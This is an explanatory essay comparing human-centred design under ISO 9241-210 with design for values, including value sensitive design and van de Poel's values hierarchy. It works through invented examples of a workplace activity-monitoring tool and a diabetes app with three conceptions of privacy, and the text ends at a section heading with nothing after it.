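# Design for values and human-centred design: two ways from stakeholder needs to the values of an AI system

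## What are needs, values and requirements, and why connect them?

Human-centred design and design for values are two families of methods for building technology around the people it affects. Human-centred design starts from what people are trying to do in a particular setting and what they need in order to do it. Design for values starts from morally important values, such as privacy, safety or justice, and works towards features that respect them. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw on both. Both have to end in a list of statements precise enough for engineers to build from and testers to check. Most of the difficulty is in getting from what people say to that list, and the field has a separate word for each step.

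### A complaint about a monitoring tool

In an invented example, an insurance office plans to install software that records keyboard and mouse activity. A trained model labels each stretch of the day as work or pause, and a manager sees the result as a coloured timeline for every employee. When the developers ask a claims handler what she thinks of the plan, she says, "I don't want my manager to see when I pause."

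Read literally, her sentence expresses a preference for a version of the tool that hides pauses over one that shows them. A preference ranks options without giving a reason, and it can reverse when the options change. If the version that hid her pauses also counted her keystrokes minute by minute, she might well go back to the one that showed them.

Behind the preference there may be a need, which is something a person requires to reach a goal or avoid a harm in a given situation. *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on how to write down what users require, defines a user need slightly more narrowly, as a prerequisite for reaching an intended outcome in a specific context of use. One of its examples is a speaker with a fixed time slot, who needs to know how much time is left in order to finish on time. ISO adds that a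 need is independent of any proposed solution. A clock would meet the speaker's need, but so would a colleague holding up a card with the time left.

The claims handler's need is harder to identify. She may have a wrist injury and need to rest her hands every half-hour without being penalised, or she may think through difficult claims away from the keyboard and need that time to count as work. Hiding the pauses would serve neither need if the manager still received a daily total of active minutes. A rule against using the timeline in appraisals might serve both, even if every pause stayed visible.

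Suppose the developers then ask her why she minds, and she answers that what she does with two minutes is her own business. An interviewer might write down "privacy" or "autonomy". She used neither word, so the label is already an interpretation. Either word names a stated value, which is what a person says is important in life, or what a listener takes her to be saying. This is close to the definition current in value sensitive design, the best-known method of designing for values. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, cites Batya Friedman and David Hendry, who define values as the things people find important in life, especially where these are ethical or moral.

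Van de Poel accepts that definition as a broad characterisation but points to a gap in it. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that does not make discrimination valuable. He therefore separates out moral values, which are what there is good reason to value, whether or not a given person values them. In the insurance office, a manager might say that watching the older staff more closely matters to him. That is a value under the broad definition, but the developers have no moral reason to build for it. Building for the claims handler's privacy is much easier to justify, though it too needs an argument, since an employer has some legitimate interest in whether people work the hours it pays for.

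*What is Design for Values?*, from the Delft Design for Values institute at Delft University of Technology, draws the same distinction. In its terms, a product has social acceptance if the relevant stakeholders accept it, and moral acceptability if it respects all the relevant moral values. A product can have either one without the other. For example, staff who fear for their jobs might accept the timeline without complaint even if it is morally unacceptable.

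Even if the office agrees that privacy matters, a programmer still doesn't know what to build. A norm states what respecting a value demands in a particular setting, usually as a command or a prohibition, such as "do not let managers trace short pauses to individual employees". A design requirement goes further and states a testable property that the system must have. In this case, it might be that the dashboard shows activity only as a daily total for teams of eight or more, and that the software stores no start or end time for any pause under ten minutes. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a project on digital farming, applies the same steps to autonomy. One of its norms is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one of its requirements is that the system always shows the different options for action.

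ISO's general definition of a requirement is a condition or capability that a system must have to satisfy an agreement, standard, specification or other formally imposed document. ISO also notes that user requirements are not requirements on the users. For example, "Employees shall keep pauses under five minutes" is a rule for the staff, not a user requirement, even if it appears in the specification.

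IoF2020 describes these steps as translation from one layer into the next, and none of them is a deduction. The figure of ten minutes, for example, does not follow from privacy, and somebody else could have chosen five. Designers who work from values therefore often record the links in a diagram called a values hierarchy, so that others can see and dispute the choices.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

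A stakeholder is, roughly, anyone with something at stake in a system, but definitions differ in breadth. ISO's 2019 standard on user requirements defines stakeholders as individuals and organisations that have a right, share, claim or interest in the system. ISO's later technical report, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or perceives itself to be affected. Under the second definition, the claims handler is a stakeholder if she believes that the tool affects her.

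Value sensitive design distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology or, as Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* adds, with its output. Indirect stakeholders do not interact with it but are still affected by it. In the insurance office, the manager who reads the timeline and the technician who maintains the software are direct stakeholders. Customers are indirect stakeholders, since the staff may process their claims faster, or with less thought, because they know a model is timing them.

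The claims handler is hard to classify. If the software runs in the background and she never sees her own timeline, she is arguably an indirect stakeholder, though one could reply that she interacts with it every time she presses a key. Nobody has more to lose, so her position shows why designers distinguish between direct and indirect stakeholders. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. A team that looked only at the people who open the dashboard could build a timeline that managers find quick, accurate and pleasant, and call it a success without considering its effect on her.

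The category of indirect stakeholders has no natural limit. The University of Washington's *Glossary* of value sensitive design terms includes groups, institutions and whole societies, but only those that the technology "might reasonably" affect, so the designer has to judge what is reasonable.

### Why a builder needs a method

Software has to do something definite in every situation. For the monitoring tool, somebody must decide how many seconds without typing count as a pause, and whether a phone call with a customer counts as one. Because a trained model does the sorting, somebody must choose the examples it is trained on and how high its confidence score must be before it colours part of someone's afternoon red. Somebody must also decide who may open the timeline and how long the office keeps it. If nobody sets a limit, the database will probably keep everything by default.

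People complain, wish for things and tell stories about what happened to a colleague, but they do not talk in terms of needs, values and requirements. Systems engineers have long allowed for this in their definitions. According to SEBoK's *Stakeholder Needs and Requirements (glossary)*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, stakeholder needs include wants, desires, expectations and perceived constraints, while requirements are the "structured and more formal statements" that engineers make from them.

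Without a method, that transformation tends to fail in one of two ways. A developer can take the claims handler's request literally and delete the pause display, leaving her with a daily total that counts against her just as much. Or the company can publish a principle that it respects employees' privacy, which is so abstract that programmers could build almost anything from it. Van de Poel makes this second point more broadly, arguing that values are too general and abstract to guide design directly.

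A method puts steps between the complaint and the code, and leaves a written record of them. The claims handler, or someone speaking for her, can find out what became of her objection, and a developer who wants to change ten minutes to two can find out what the ten minutes were for. The record does not make ten minutes the correct choice, since an office can also document a bad decision well.

### Where the two approaches come from

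Human-centred design comes from usability work and ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system. ISO published a standard for it, ISO 13407, in June 1999. ISO's *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999) rests on four principles: active involvement of users and a clear understanding of their tasks, a suitable division of work between people and technology, repeated revision of the design, and a team from several disciplines. ISO replaced it in 2010 with ISO 9241-210. The second edition of that standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), is a minor revision of the first, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. ISO says the principles have hardly changed since 1999, but the text now contains requirements as well as recommendations.

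The current standard's stated aim is to make interactive systems usable and useful by focusing on users, their needs and their requirements. ISO says "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because the standard also addresses effects on people other than users, though it acknowledges that in practice many treat the terms as synonyms. A companion standard widens the aim from usability to what ISO calls human-centred quality, which includes avoiding harm from use, whether to users or to others. ISO's technical report defines that harm in terms of health, safety, finances and the environment. It does not list loss of privacy, so the claims handler's objection would have to be based on harm to her health or her pay.

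Value sensitive design began in human–computer interaction, the research field that studies how people use computers. Van de Poel dates the work of Batya Friedman and her colleagues from the 1980s; the group's own page, *About VSD*, gives the 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes an approach, grounded in theory, that takes human values into account at every stage of a design and aims to be "principled and comprehensive". It combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations examine whom a technology affects and what the values at stake mean, empirical ones study the people concerned, and technical ones examine how well particular mechanisms support particular values. The approach also distinguishes the designers' values, the values that the technology explicitly supports and the stakeholders' values. These could easily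 differ in the insurance office, where the developer might care about accuracy, the product might be advertised as improving productivity, and the staff might want to be left alone.

Similar methods developed in other fields, and "design for values" became their collective label. Van de Poel uses it as an umbrella term for value sensitive design, value-based engineering, ethics-by-design and methods devoted to a single value, such as privacy-by-design. These methods all emphasise morally important values, consider them before problems appear, and address them systematically throughout the design process. They also assume that a technology's design, and not only its use, carries values. The term also has a narrower sense at Delft University of Technology, where Delft Design for Values defines it as an approach developed at the university, with value sensitive design as a close relative. The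 umbrella sense is more useful for a comparison with human-centred design because the narrower sense would exclude value sensitive design, which has the longest record of these methods.

Both approaches draw on participatory design, in which the people affected take part in making the design decisions. Delft Design for Values calls it "a way to democratize design". The claims handler takes part in the design if she sits in the meeting that sets the ten minutes and her vote counts, not merely if she voices her objection in an interview. ISO's standard has user involvement throughout development among its principles, and Van de Poel recommends participatory design as useful for design for values. But a team can involve people a great deal and still decide everything itself.

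Writers use all these names in different ways. In writing about AI, "human-centred" often covers any method that takes human values seriously, including value sensitive design. The definitions also overlap. ISO's definition of stakeholders includes people whom a system affects indirectly, and Delft Design for Values lists ease of use and effectiveness, which are close to ISO's usability, among the values that stakeholders hold. Public Sphere Project advises practitioners of value sensitive design to start with a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to their work. Human-centred design starts with the context of use.

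So the two approaches differ in starting point and emphasis, and a single project can combine them. In the insurance office, a human-centred team would probably begin by watching how managers and claims handlers work and finding out what each needs from the tool. A team designing for values would ask sooner what privacy and fair treatment require in that office, and whether the manager's wish to see the pauses deserves support.

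## How does human-centred design turn needs into requirements?

Teams that formally follow human-centred design work from ISO 9241-210, whose 2019 edition is still current. In June 2026 ISO published a companion, ISO 9241-222, which organisations can use to assess their own human-centred practice.

A team can fit the standard into whatever development process it already has, including one that delivers software in short cycles, because the standard is not itself a development process.

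In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A team that claims conformance must satisfy every requirement. It must also work out which recommendations apply, explain why the others don't, and state whether it followed the ones that do. A team can therefore conform even if it states that it didn't follow some of the recommendations that apply. This matters for the claims handler in the insurance office, because much of what could help her is only recommended.

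### The six principles, and whom they cover

The principles of human-centred design are all recommendations. The design should be based on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, and users should take part throughout. Evaluation from the users' point of view should drive and refine the design, and the process should be iterative. The design should address the whole user experience, and the team should combine the skills and perspectives of several disciplines.

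Some of these principles require less or more than they seem to. Users should be actively involved, but ISO counts being a source of data as active involvement, so interviewing the claims handler would probably be enough. There is a good argument for iteration, since many needs emerge only during development, when people have a proposal to react to and can express their needs better. The claims handler may not realise that a daily total bothers her until she sees her own.

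For ISO, the "whole user experience" includes job satisfaction, the elimination of monotony, and the division of work between people and machines. ISO warns against automating everything the technology can do and leaving people with whatever remains. The tasks left to people should make sense to them as a whole.

"Human-centred" is broader than "user-centred", though people often treat the two as synonyms. ISO recommends identifying every relevant group, including people whom the system affects only indirectly. Its idea of a user is also broad, covering those who operate a system, those who rely on its output and those who maintain it. The manager and the technician in the insurance office are both users. The customers are not, but they still belong in the analysis, as does the claims handler, whether or not she is classed as a user.

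The mistake is easy to make because the standard's formal definition of human-centred design mentions only usability and use, and the other stakeholders appear in a note underneath. Practice may also encourage it. In *Human-Centered vs. User-Centered Approaches to Information System Design*, Gasson argues that newer approaches such as interaction design still treat people as users of technology. She attributes this to an emphasis on closing the problem, which leaves no room to examine the issues a human-centred approach should raise.

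### Four activities

ISO requires four activities: understanding and specifying the context of use, specifying the user requirements, producing design solutions, and evaluating the design. A project can begin with any of them. For example, if people are complaining about an existing system, the team can start by evaluating it.

The context-of-use description has to cover the users and other stakeholder groups, the users' characteristics, their goals and tasks, and the technical, physical, social and cultural environment. In the insurance office, the team would record how claims handlers divide their day between typing, reading and phoning, and what the staff think of management. The team should also record possible harm to health and safety. ISO's example is excessive workload from badly paced work in a call centre, which is similar to working in an office that times every claim.

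Once the team has specified the requirements, it produces designs and makes them concrete enough for people to try. ISO advises against putting too much time or money into an early working prototype, because the team may then be reluctant to change it. When the designers hand a solution to the programmers, they should explain and justify their decisions, especially where they made trade-offs.

Evaluation can mean testing with users or inspection by experts using guidelines. In testing, users should carry out real tasks instead of watching a demonstration. Inspection is quicker, but ISO cautions that it becomes less reliable the more the inspectors' knowledge differs from the users'. A consultant who has never handled a claim might find the timeline clear and not notice that it shows every phone call as a pause.

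ISO also recommends monitoring the system long term, because some effects appear only after people have used it for a while. A formal follow-up might take place six months to a year after installation. By then the claims handlers might have learned to tap a key now and then while they think, so the timeline would mostly record those taps.

### Clause 7.3: from needs to requirements

The step from needs to requirements takes up little more than a page of the standard. The team should first identify the needs of users and other stakeholders, taking the context of use into account. "Hide my pauses" would not count as a need, because it describes a solution.

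The team then derives the requirements. ISO lists five things that the specification must contain, shown here with invented entries for the insurance office.

| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The intended context of use | Managers check the timeline weekly; claims handlers spend about a third of the day on the phone |
| Requirements derived from user needs and the context of use | A manager can see which teams have more claims than they can process |
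| Requirements from ergonomics, standards and guidelines | A colour-blind manager can read the timeline |
| Usability requirements with measurable criteria | Nine in ten managers find their team's weekly workload within a minute |
| Organisational requirements that directly affect the user | Staff answer customer calls within thirty seconds |

The claims handler's sore wrist has no obvious place in this table. If the team counts her as a user, her need to rest belongs in the second row. Otherwise, it can enter only through the context of use, where the team must identify other stakeholder groups and describe their key goals and constraints. The team should also identify these groups' needs but doesn't have to, and the mandatory list includes no requirements derived from those needs. The team could therefore name customers as a stakeholder group, derive no requirements from their needs, and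 still have a complete specification.

Other parts of the clause help her more. ISO allows user requirements to include organisational changes and revised ways of working, so the specification could include a rule that keeps the timeline out of appraisals, even though it can't be built into the software. The finished specification should also be testable, consistent and up to date. The relevant stakeholders should verify it, which would give her a chance to see what happened to her complaint. But the team has to state the requirements in relation to the system's business objectives, and if the objective is to reduce idle time, her need to rest is harder to justify.

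When requirements conflict, the team should resolve the conflict and document its reasons, the factors it considered and the weight it gave them. ISO notes that this can mean revisiting earlier assumptions and involving the stakeholders concerned. It does not rank the requirements or say who makes the final decision. This may be enough for ISO's own example, accuracy against speed, because a team can measure the errors and time each version involves. A conflict between a manager's wish to see and an employee's wish not to be seen is harder to settle by measurement. The team could record the weight it gave each wish, but someone would have to make a moral judgement to set those weights.

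### What counts as success

Human-centred design measures success by usability, which has three parts. ISO defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals, and efficiency as the resources they use in relation to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

Usability depends on which goals the team specifies. A timeline that lets a manager correctly identify idle staff in ten seconds is highly usable if that is the goal. The same timeline may do badly if the goal is to share out the work fairly, because it counts thinking as idleness. In choosing between these goals, the team chooses between values before it measures anything. Satisfaction has a further weakness as a measure, because staff who expect constant surveillance may report being satisfied with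 slightly less of it.

The standard also includes values under other names, so a team could do much to respect them without ever discussing ethics. Accessibility is partly a matter of fairness towards people with disabilities, and ISO points out that many countries require it by law. The standard's seven principles for interaction design include controllability, which is close to autonomy, and error tolerance, which protects people from the consequences of small mistakes. Its advice about meaningful tasks concerns dignity at work.

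But a team can easily overlook a value that has no established place in ergonomics. Privacy is not among the seven interaction principles or the mandatory contents of the specification. A team may well add it, but one that forgets will not catch the omission by working through the standard's checklist.

### Digging beneath the stated need

ISO tells designers to identify what people need to achieve, but gives little guidance on how deeply to examine the reasons behind a request. Van der Bijl-Brouwer and Dorst (2017), in *Advancing the Strategic Impact of Human-Centred Design*, present a four-layer model. They illustrate it with a student project to design a carrier bike, a bicycle with a box in front for carrying children.

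Parents told the students that they needed a detachable rain hood. This belongs to the solution layer, which holds what people want. They wanted the hood to be easy to put up when the weather changed during a ride. This is a scenario, which describes how people want to interact with the solution in a particular context. Their goal was to protect their children from wind and rain, and the theme beneath it was protection. Unlike a goal, a theme is a need or aspiration that exists independently of the design problem, so these parents would want to protect their children even if they had never owned a bicycle.

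Parents had also mentioned that they liked being able to see their children and talk to them, and child development researchers stressed the importance of exploring the world. The students therefore changed the problem from transporting and protecting children to exploring the world together, which van der Bijl-Brouwer and Dorst connect with the theme of guidance. The students designed a transparent hood, open on the parent's side, whereas the first request alone would probably have led them to design a good rain hood.

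Designers can move between the layers by laddering, an interview technique in which they ask "why" to reach deeper layers and "how" to return to concrete ones. Van der Bijl-Brouwer and Dorst think laddering can eventually reach human values that do not depend on the problem. They say most human-centred design methods concentrate on scenarios, and only more recent ones reach themes.

In the insurance office, the claims handler's solution is to hide the pauses. Her scenario might be stretching her hands without worrying about the screen, and her goal might be a working day without pain or a bad appraisal. The theme could be health or control over her own time. The manager might start with the coloured timeline, then describe a weekly check on workloads, and also arrive at control as the theme.

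Van der Bijl-Brouwer and Dorst found a shared theme of this kind in a workshop on the shortage of social housing in an Australian state. The original brief treated the problem as one of mutual obligation, in which the state provides temporary housing and tenants improve their circumstances and move on. The group found that control and autonomy mattered to everyone involved. It then compared housing with teaching, where a good teacher takes over the parts of a task that are too hard for the learner and withdraws as the learner improves. Participants realised that housing providers took control by imposing rules but never withdrew. This account of the problem is more useful than "tenants don't move on", but knowing that everyone wants control does not settle how much each should have.

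Neither case shows that the model leads to better designs. Van der Bijl-Brouwer and Dorst acknowledge that they explained the bicycle in retrospect and have no evidence of how the students reached their new view of the problem. The housing workshop was part of a training programme for senior public servants, and the account mentions no tenants among the participants.

Themes are close to stated values, but they are not moral values, because the model describes what matters to people without testing whether it deserves support. For example, a manager who wants to watch older staff more closely could answer a few "why" questions and arrive at "responsibility", which sounds much better than closer monitoring.

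### Carrying the approach over to AI

ISO's examples of interactive systems include vending machines and digital television, and the standard has no separate clause on systems that learn from data. Its advice on dividing work between people and machines still applies to such systems, and this division is a main theme in writing on "human-centred AI". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that a system can combine high levels of automation and human control.

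Saleema Amershi and her colleagues at Microsoft gave more detailed advice in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). Their eighteen guidelines cover a person's first contact with a system, normal use, the moments when the system is wrong, and use over time. Designers should make clear how well the system does its job, let people correct it easily, and make clear why it did what it did. Explaining why the system acted goes beyond ISO's principle of self-descriptiveness, which is about users knowing where they are in a dialogue and what they can do next. A system could meet that principle without showing a manager why the model coloured an afternoon red.

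Guidelines like these mostly concern the person using the product. In the insurance office that would be the manager, who would learn how often the model mistakes a phone call for a pause and could correct the label. But the claims handler is the one who knows whether she was on the phone. A team would have to decide to let her correct the label too, and that depends on whether they count her as a user.

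### Is it enough?

Pouwels and van Turnhout (2025), in *Scaffolding Solution-Oriented Ethical Design Reflection*, report a growing concern that human-centred design is "not enough". An individual's needs may conflict with a group's, and people's short-term goals may conflict with their long-term good. They mention addictive games and "smart vapes". A player may reach every goal in an addictive game effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, but later regret the time spent playing.

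Their main evidence is a student project in the Netherlands. WeValuate is a text-heavy online tool in which citizens work through political dilemmas as if they were policymakers. It attracted mainly older, well-educated men. Over eight weeks, four student teams worked closely with practically educated young people to redesign it for them, testing prototypes along the way. One proposal added a live chat and a map comparing each participant's opinion with those of their peers. Another used short, emotional videos, swiping and personalised content to draw people in, then gradually introduced the harder material.

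The young people liked the designs. They felt more confident about giving their views, and some were proud of them. Pouwels and van Turnhout nevertheless argue that the designs undermined the tool's purpose. Municipalities wanted unbiased individual opinions, but the new features exposed participants to peer influence while they were still forming their views. Personalisation risked creating echo chambers, and emotional framing could displace reasoned discussion.

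This evidence is suggestive but weak, because Pouwels and van Turnhout analysed the designs after the project and do not report measuring whether anyone's opinion shifted. Their standard is also open to dispute. They invoke deliberative democracy, in which citizens should hear one another's reasons, so a chat does not obviously threaten it. A defender of human-centred design could add that the students applied it badly. The municipality was a stakeholder, and a team that had asked what the municipality needed could have made independent answers a requirement.

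That defence works when somebody in the project speaks for the collective interest. It is much weaker when nobody does, as with the quality of public debate or the interests of people not yet born. ISO has a short clause on sustainability, which covers economic, social and environmental considerations, but it contains no requirements. Long-term monitoring would help to detect slow harm. However, ISO adds that the team need not address such effects immediately and can use the findings when it next modifies the system. For an addictive product, that may be rather late. (Pouwels and van Turnhout also doubt that value sensitive design solves the problem, since their students could list values and still not see what their own features did to them.)

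Marc Steen, who practised human-centred design at the Dutch research organisation TNO, has given the fullest reply, though he is also one of the method's sharper critics. In *The fragility of human-centred design*, Steen (2008) studied a project in which he worked on two telecom applications, one for police officers and one for informal carers of people with dementia. Ideally, what designers learn from users steers a project, but he began the study frustrated that, in his experience, technological choices or short-term financial concerns often overruled it, and clients could simply do something else.

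Steen also found that his team heard mainly what it was ready to hear. In the first workshop with the police, it chose the problem that best matched the scope of its telecom project. When officers complained about the woollen trousers their managers wanted them to wear, the team treated this as off the subject. Steen later thought the team could have learned a lot from the complaint about how a police force accepts or resists new things. Almost all the carers cried during their interviews, but the team's report left this out, and Steen, looking at a table of percentages, had not thought to ask. One colleague remarked that the team itself needed to find people with a problem that matched its solution.

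Steen concludes that designers have to balance openness to other people with their own ideas and the need to reach decisions. He develops this into a defence of the approach in a later handbook chapter, *Human-Centred Design and its inherent ethical qualities*. He finds the ethics in the work itself, in the feelings, thoughts and actions of those involved, their face-to-face encounters, and the way they manage a project's repeated cycles. The process needs curiosity and learning, but also creation and decision. On this view, asking why the carers cried and letting the answer change the design are both part of doing the job properly.

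Human-centred design can do more than give users what they ask for. The carers' application was meant to encourage carers to share their tasks with others instead of doing everything themselves, which concerns their long-term interest far more than their immediate wishes. But Steen describes this as a direction that the team thought would benefit them. The designers introduced the long-term interest through their own judgement, and the method did not require them to defend it.

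The reply is weaker for people who never meet a designer. Meeting the claims handler can make a designer more attentive to her, but not to a customer whose claim the handler will rush next year. The reply also does not answer Steen's original complaint, because attentiveness gives a designer no power over a client. A designer could spend a week beside the claims handler, understand her wrist problem and her worries about her appraisal, and record it all carefully. The company could then install the timeline exactly as planned, and the project could still conform to ISO 9241-210, as long as the team stated which recommendations it had not followed.

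## How does design for values turn values into requirements?

A team designing for values would raise the issue of privacy in the insurance office before anyone had drawn the timeline. If it followed value sensitive design, it would study the issue through three kinds of investigation. It would then have to turn privacy into requirements that a programmer can implement.

### Three investigations that correct one another

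In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the tool affects and what the values at stake mean. Much of this is desk work. The team might list managers, claims handlers and customers, then consider whether privacy at work means that people are not observed or that they have a say in who observes them. In the empirical investigation, the team goes to the people themselves. In the technical investigation, engineers both build and evaluate solutions, according to *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020). Van de Poel adds the task of examining the value issues that the technology itself raises. For example, logging software that keeps every timestamp by default raises such an issue even if nobody mentions it in an interview.

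The investigations can overlap or come in any order, because each can change the results of the others. Suppose the office team decides that privacy means hiding individual pauses from managers, and builds a dashboard that shows totals for teams of eight. During a trial in August, seven of the eight people in one team are on holiday, so the total shows only one person's pauses. This technical result makes the office team reconsider its concept of privacy, which did not account for small groups. When the claims handlers see the prototype, they say they would mind less if they could mark an hour as "difficult claim" themselves. Their idea of privacy is closer to control than to concealment, and nobody had thought of it at the start.

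Systems that learn give a further reason to repeat the work. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen (2024) point out in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design* that a system which adjusts its behaviour over time can stop embodying a value its designers built in. They describe Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel's version of the method, in which the team repeats a cycle of context analysis, value identification, design requirements and prototyping throughout the system's life, including after release. In the insurance office, somebody would have to check the timeline again each time the company retrained the model.

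None of this specifies when a team should stop repeating the investigations. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list who decides this, and how, among their open questions.

### Conceptualisation: three meanings of privacy in one app

The investigations also leave open exactly how a value becomes a requirement. Van de Poel divides this step into two parts. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means, largely without reference to a particular context. Specification then translates the value into norms and design requirements for one context.

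Specification usually assumes some conception of the value, so a team that skips conceptualisation has probably adopted one without noticing. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) say in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that people often overlook how different conceptions of a value lead to different design requirements. Delft Design for Values (2018), in an account of one of van de Poel's lectures, criticises his earlier work for giving conceptualisation too little weight.

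Van de Poel shows why this matters with an e-health app and three conceptions of privacy from the moral and legal literature. To make his example concrete, suppose the app collects blood-sugar readings from people with diabetes and warns them of dangerous trends.

One conception of privacy is secrecy, which means that information about a person is private as long as others do not know it. The app should then collect only the personal data it needs for its main functions, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after some time. The diabetes app could, for example, calculate the warnings on the phone and send nothing to the company.

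If privacy instead means control, people must be able to decide what information they share, with whom and for what purposes. Lawyers call this informed consent, and the European Union's data protection regulation often expresses it that way. The app then needs an interface where users can make and later revise these choices, and a database that records them. This version may well hold more data than the one designed for secrecy, since each reading needs a record of who may see it.

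The third conception, contextual integrity, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Most people think it appropriate for their doctor to have their medical data but would object if their employer had it. The designers must therefore establish the norms of data sharing beforehand and build the app to regulate the flow of data accordingly.

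The table gives one possible specification of each conception. The details are invented, but they follow van de Poel's general requirements.

| Privacy as | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others do not learn a user's readings | Calculate warnings on the phone; collect no name or address; delete readings after ninety days |
| Control | Nobody receives readings without the user's informed agreement | Ask separately about each recipient and purpose; record every choice; let users withdraw consent on the same screen |
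| Contextual integrity | Readings go only where the norms of health care allow | Agree the permitted recipients with patients and clinicians before building; send readings only to those recipients; provide no export to employers |

All three specifications could be called "privacy-friendly", but the apps would behave very differently. Suppose an employer offers a bonus to staff who share their readings. The company behind the secret app has no readings to hand over. The control app lets each user accept or refuse, though refusing becomes conspicuous once most colleagues have accepted. The contextual app blocks the transfer, even for a user who understands the offer and wants the money.

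The ranking changes if a user collapses and an ambulance crew needs her readings. The secret app can't help unless the crew can open her phone. The control app helps only if she thought of ambulance crews when she made her choices, and the contextual app helps only if its designers included them among the permitted recipients.

Van de Poel does not say which conception is best, and the two situations suggest why it would be hard to say in general. Contextual integrity protects people from pressure to consent, but it relies on existing norms, which may be unjust or, for a new kind of data, may not exist yet. Control respects people's choices but burdens them with a great many decisions. A team can combine conceptions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example of privacy includes confidentiality, which is close to secrecy, as well as two forms of control, informed consent and a right to have one's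 data erased.

### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 as a tool for specification. Values are at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom, and each level can have sublevels. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give part of a hierarchy for privacy. The norm of informed consent leads to a requirement that users actively opt in, and the norm of confidentiality leads to homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it.

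In a larger hierarchy for biofuels, van de Poel places sustainability at the top and divides it into justice between generations, justice within the present generation and care for nature. Justice within the present generation leads to several norms, including one against raising food prices. He derives two requirements from that norm: the fuel crop should not be edible, and growing it should not compete with food for farmland and other inputs.

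Neither requirement would be enough alone. A fuel made from an inedible plant does not use up food directly, but growing that plant in a former wheat field still reduces the supply of wheat.

Looked at from below, each element exists for the sake of something above it. The crop is inedible for the sake of stable food prices, and stable food prices matter for the sake of justice. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, following van de Poel, distinguish four more specific relations that this phrase can cover. The diabetes app could contain all of them:

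- **Means.** Encrypting the readings is a means to confidentiality.
- **Contributing goal.** Confidentiality is a goal in its own right, and achieving it contributes to privacy.
- **Enabler.** A database of consent choices makes control possible but gives nobody any control by itself.
- **Removal of an obstacle.** Replacing a forty-page policy with two plain sentences removes something that stood in the way of informed consent.

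The differences matter when a team wants to change something. It can swap one means for another that works as well, so using a better form of encryption doesn't reduce privacy, but dropping confidentiality would remove part of privacy itself. The database is easy to overrate, because it can pass every technical test while the consent screen is so confusing that people choose at random. The two plain sentences do little for users who were never going to read a policy of any length, because they remove an obstacle those users didn't face.

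### Why the steps down are not deductions

Like the ten minutes in the insurance office, the ninety-day limit does not follow from the value it serves. A user who cares about privacy can consistently reject the limit, for instance because she wants to compare this winter's readings with last winter's. Each step down adds content that the level above did not contain, and people can dispute the addition.

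Designers can also choose among different requirements to meet a norm. *Designing for Values*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives the example of "the bridge should hold five times its expected load", a principle that engineers adopt for the sake of safety and can satisfy with several different bridges.

A norm that satisfies a value in one context can fail to do so in another. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), a proposal for keeping AI systems within moral bounds, describes the step from value to norm as a "counts-as" relation, in which fulfilling the norm counts as adhering to the value in a particular context. Deleting readings after ninety days may count as respecting privacy in a consumer app, but deleting a patient's records on the same schedule would probably count as negligence in a hospital.

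This looseness means that two careful teams can start from the same value and build different things. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that the hierarchy still gives people a structure for a focused debate. Someone who objects to the diabetes app can say whether she rejects the value, the conception, the norm or the number of days, and can propose a change there. A specific objection like this is much easier to answer than an objection to "the company's approach to privacy".

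A team can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what an existing requirement is for the sake of and then asking the same about the answer. Van de Poel recommends this as a way to reconstruct unstated norms and values. Suppose the insurance office's software stores the start and end of every pause. The developers might say that they need the times for accurate daily totals, and that the totals are for the sake of fair pay. They might instead discover that nobody chose to store the times and the database simply does it, in which case the requirement has no support and they can drop it.

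Asking what a requirement is for resembles the laddering that human-centred designers use in interviews, and it has the same weakness, because people can give a reason that isn't their real one. A manager who enjoys watching his staff can say that the timestamps are for fair pay. But the team can check his answer by working out what fair pay would require. Handlers should also be paid for time they spend thinking away from the keyboard, and the timestamps don't support that.

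### When is a specification good enough?

Van de Poel's test of whether design requirements are adequate is whether meeting them, as a set, counts as respecting the value they came from. For example, the diabetes app could ask for consent to every use of the data and refuse to open unless the user agrees to all of them. It would meet the requirements to ask for consent and to record the answer. But a person who needs the warnings has no real choice, so on the control conception the app does not respect her privacy.

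Van de Poel contrasts his approach with the fairness metrics of computer science, which are formulas for comparing how a system treats different groups. He objects that these metrics have no clear connection to philosophical conceptions of fairness and ignore some dimensions of fairness, including the fairness of procedures. For example, the insurance office's model might misclassify phone calls as pauses equally often for older and younger staff. A metric that compares error rates would then reveal no problem, even if no one could get an error corrected.

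He recommends starting from a broad list of possible fairness concerns in the context, then moving back and forth between general conceptions of fairness and specific metrics. The team may have to develop a new metric for its project.

A computer scientist could fairly answer that anyone can recalculate an error rate, whereas "counts as respecting" is a matter of judgement, and a team judging its own work will tend to be generous. But choosing a metric also takes judgement, and people can easily overlook that choice once they have a number. The better safeguard is probably to have someone outside the team apply the test, ideally a person whom the system affects.

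### A roadmap from human rights

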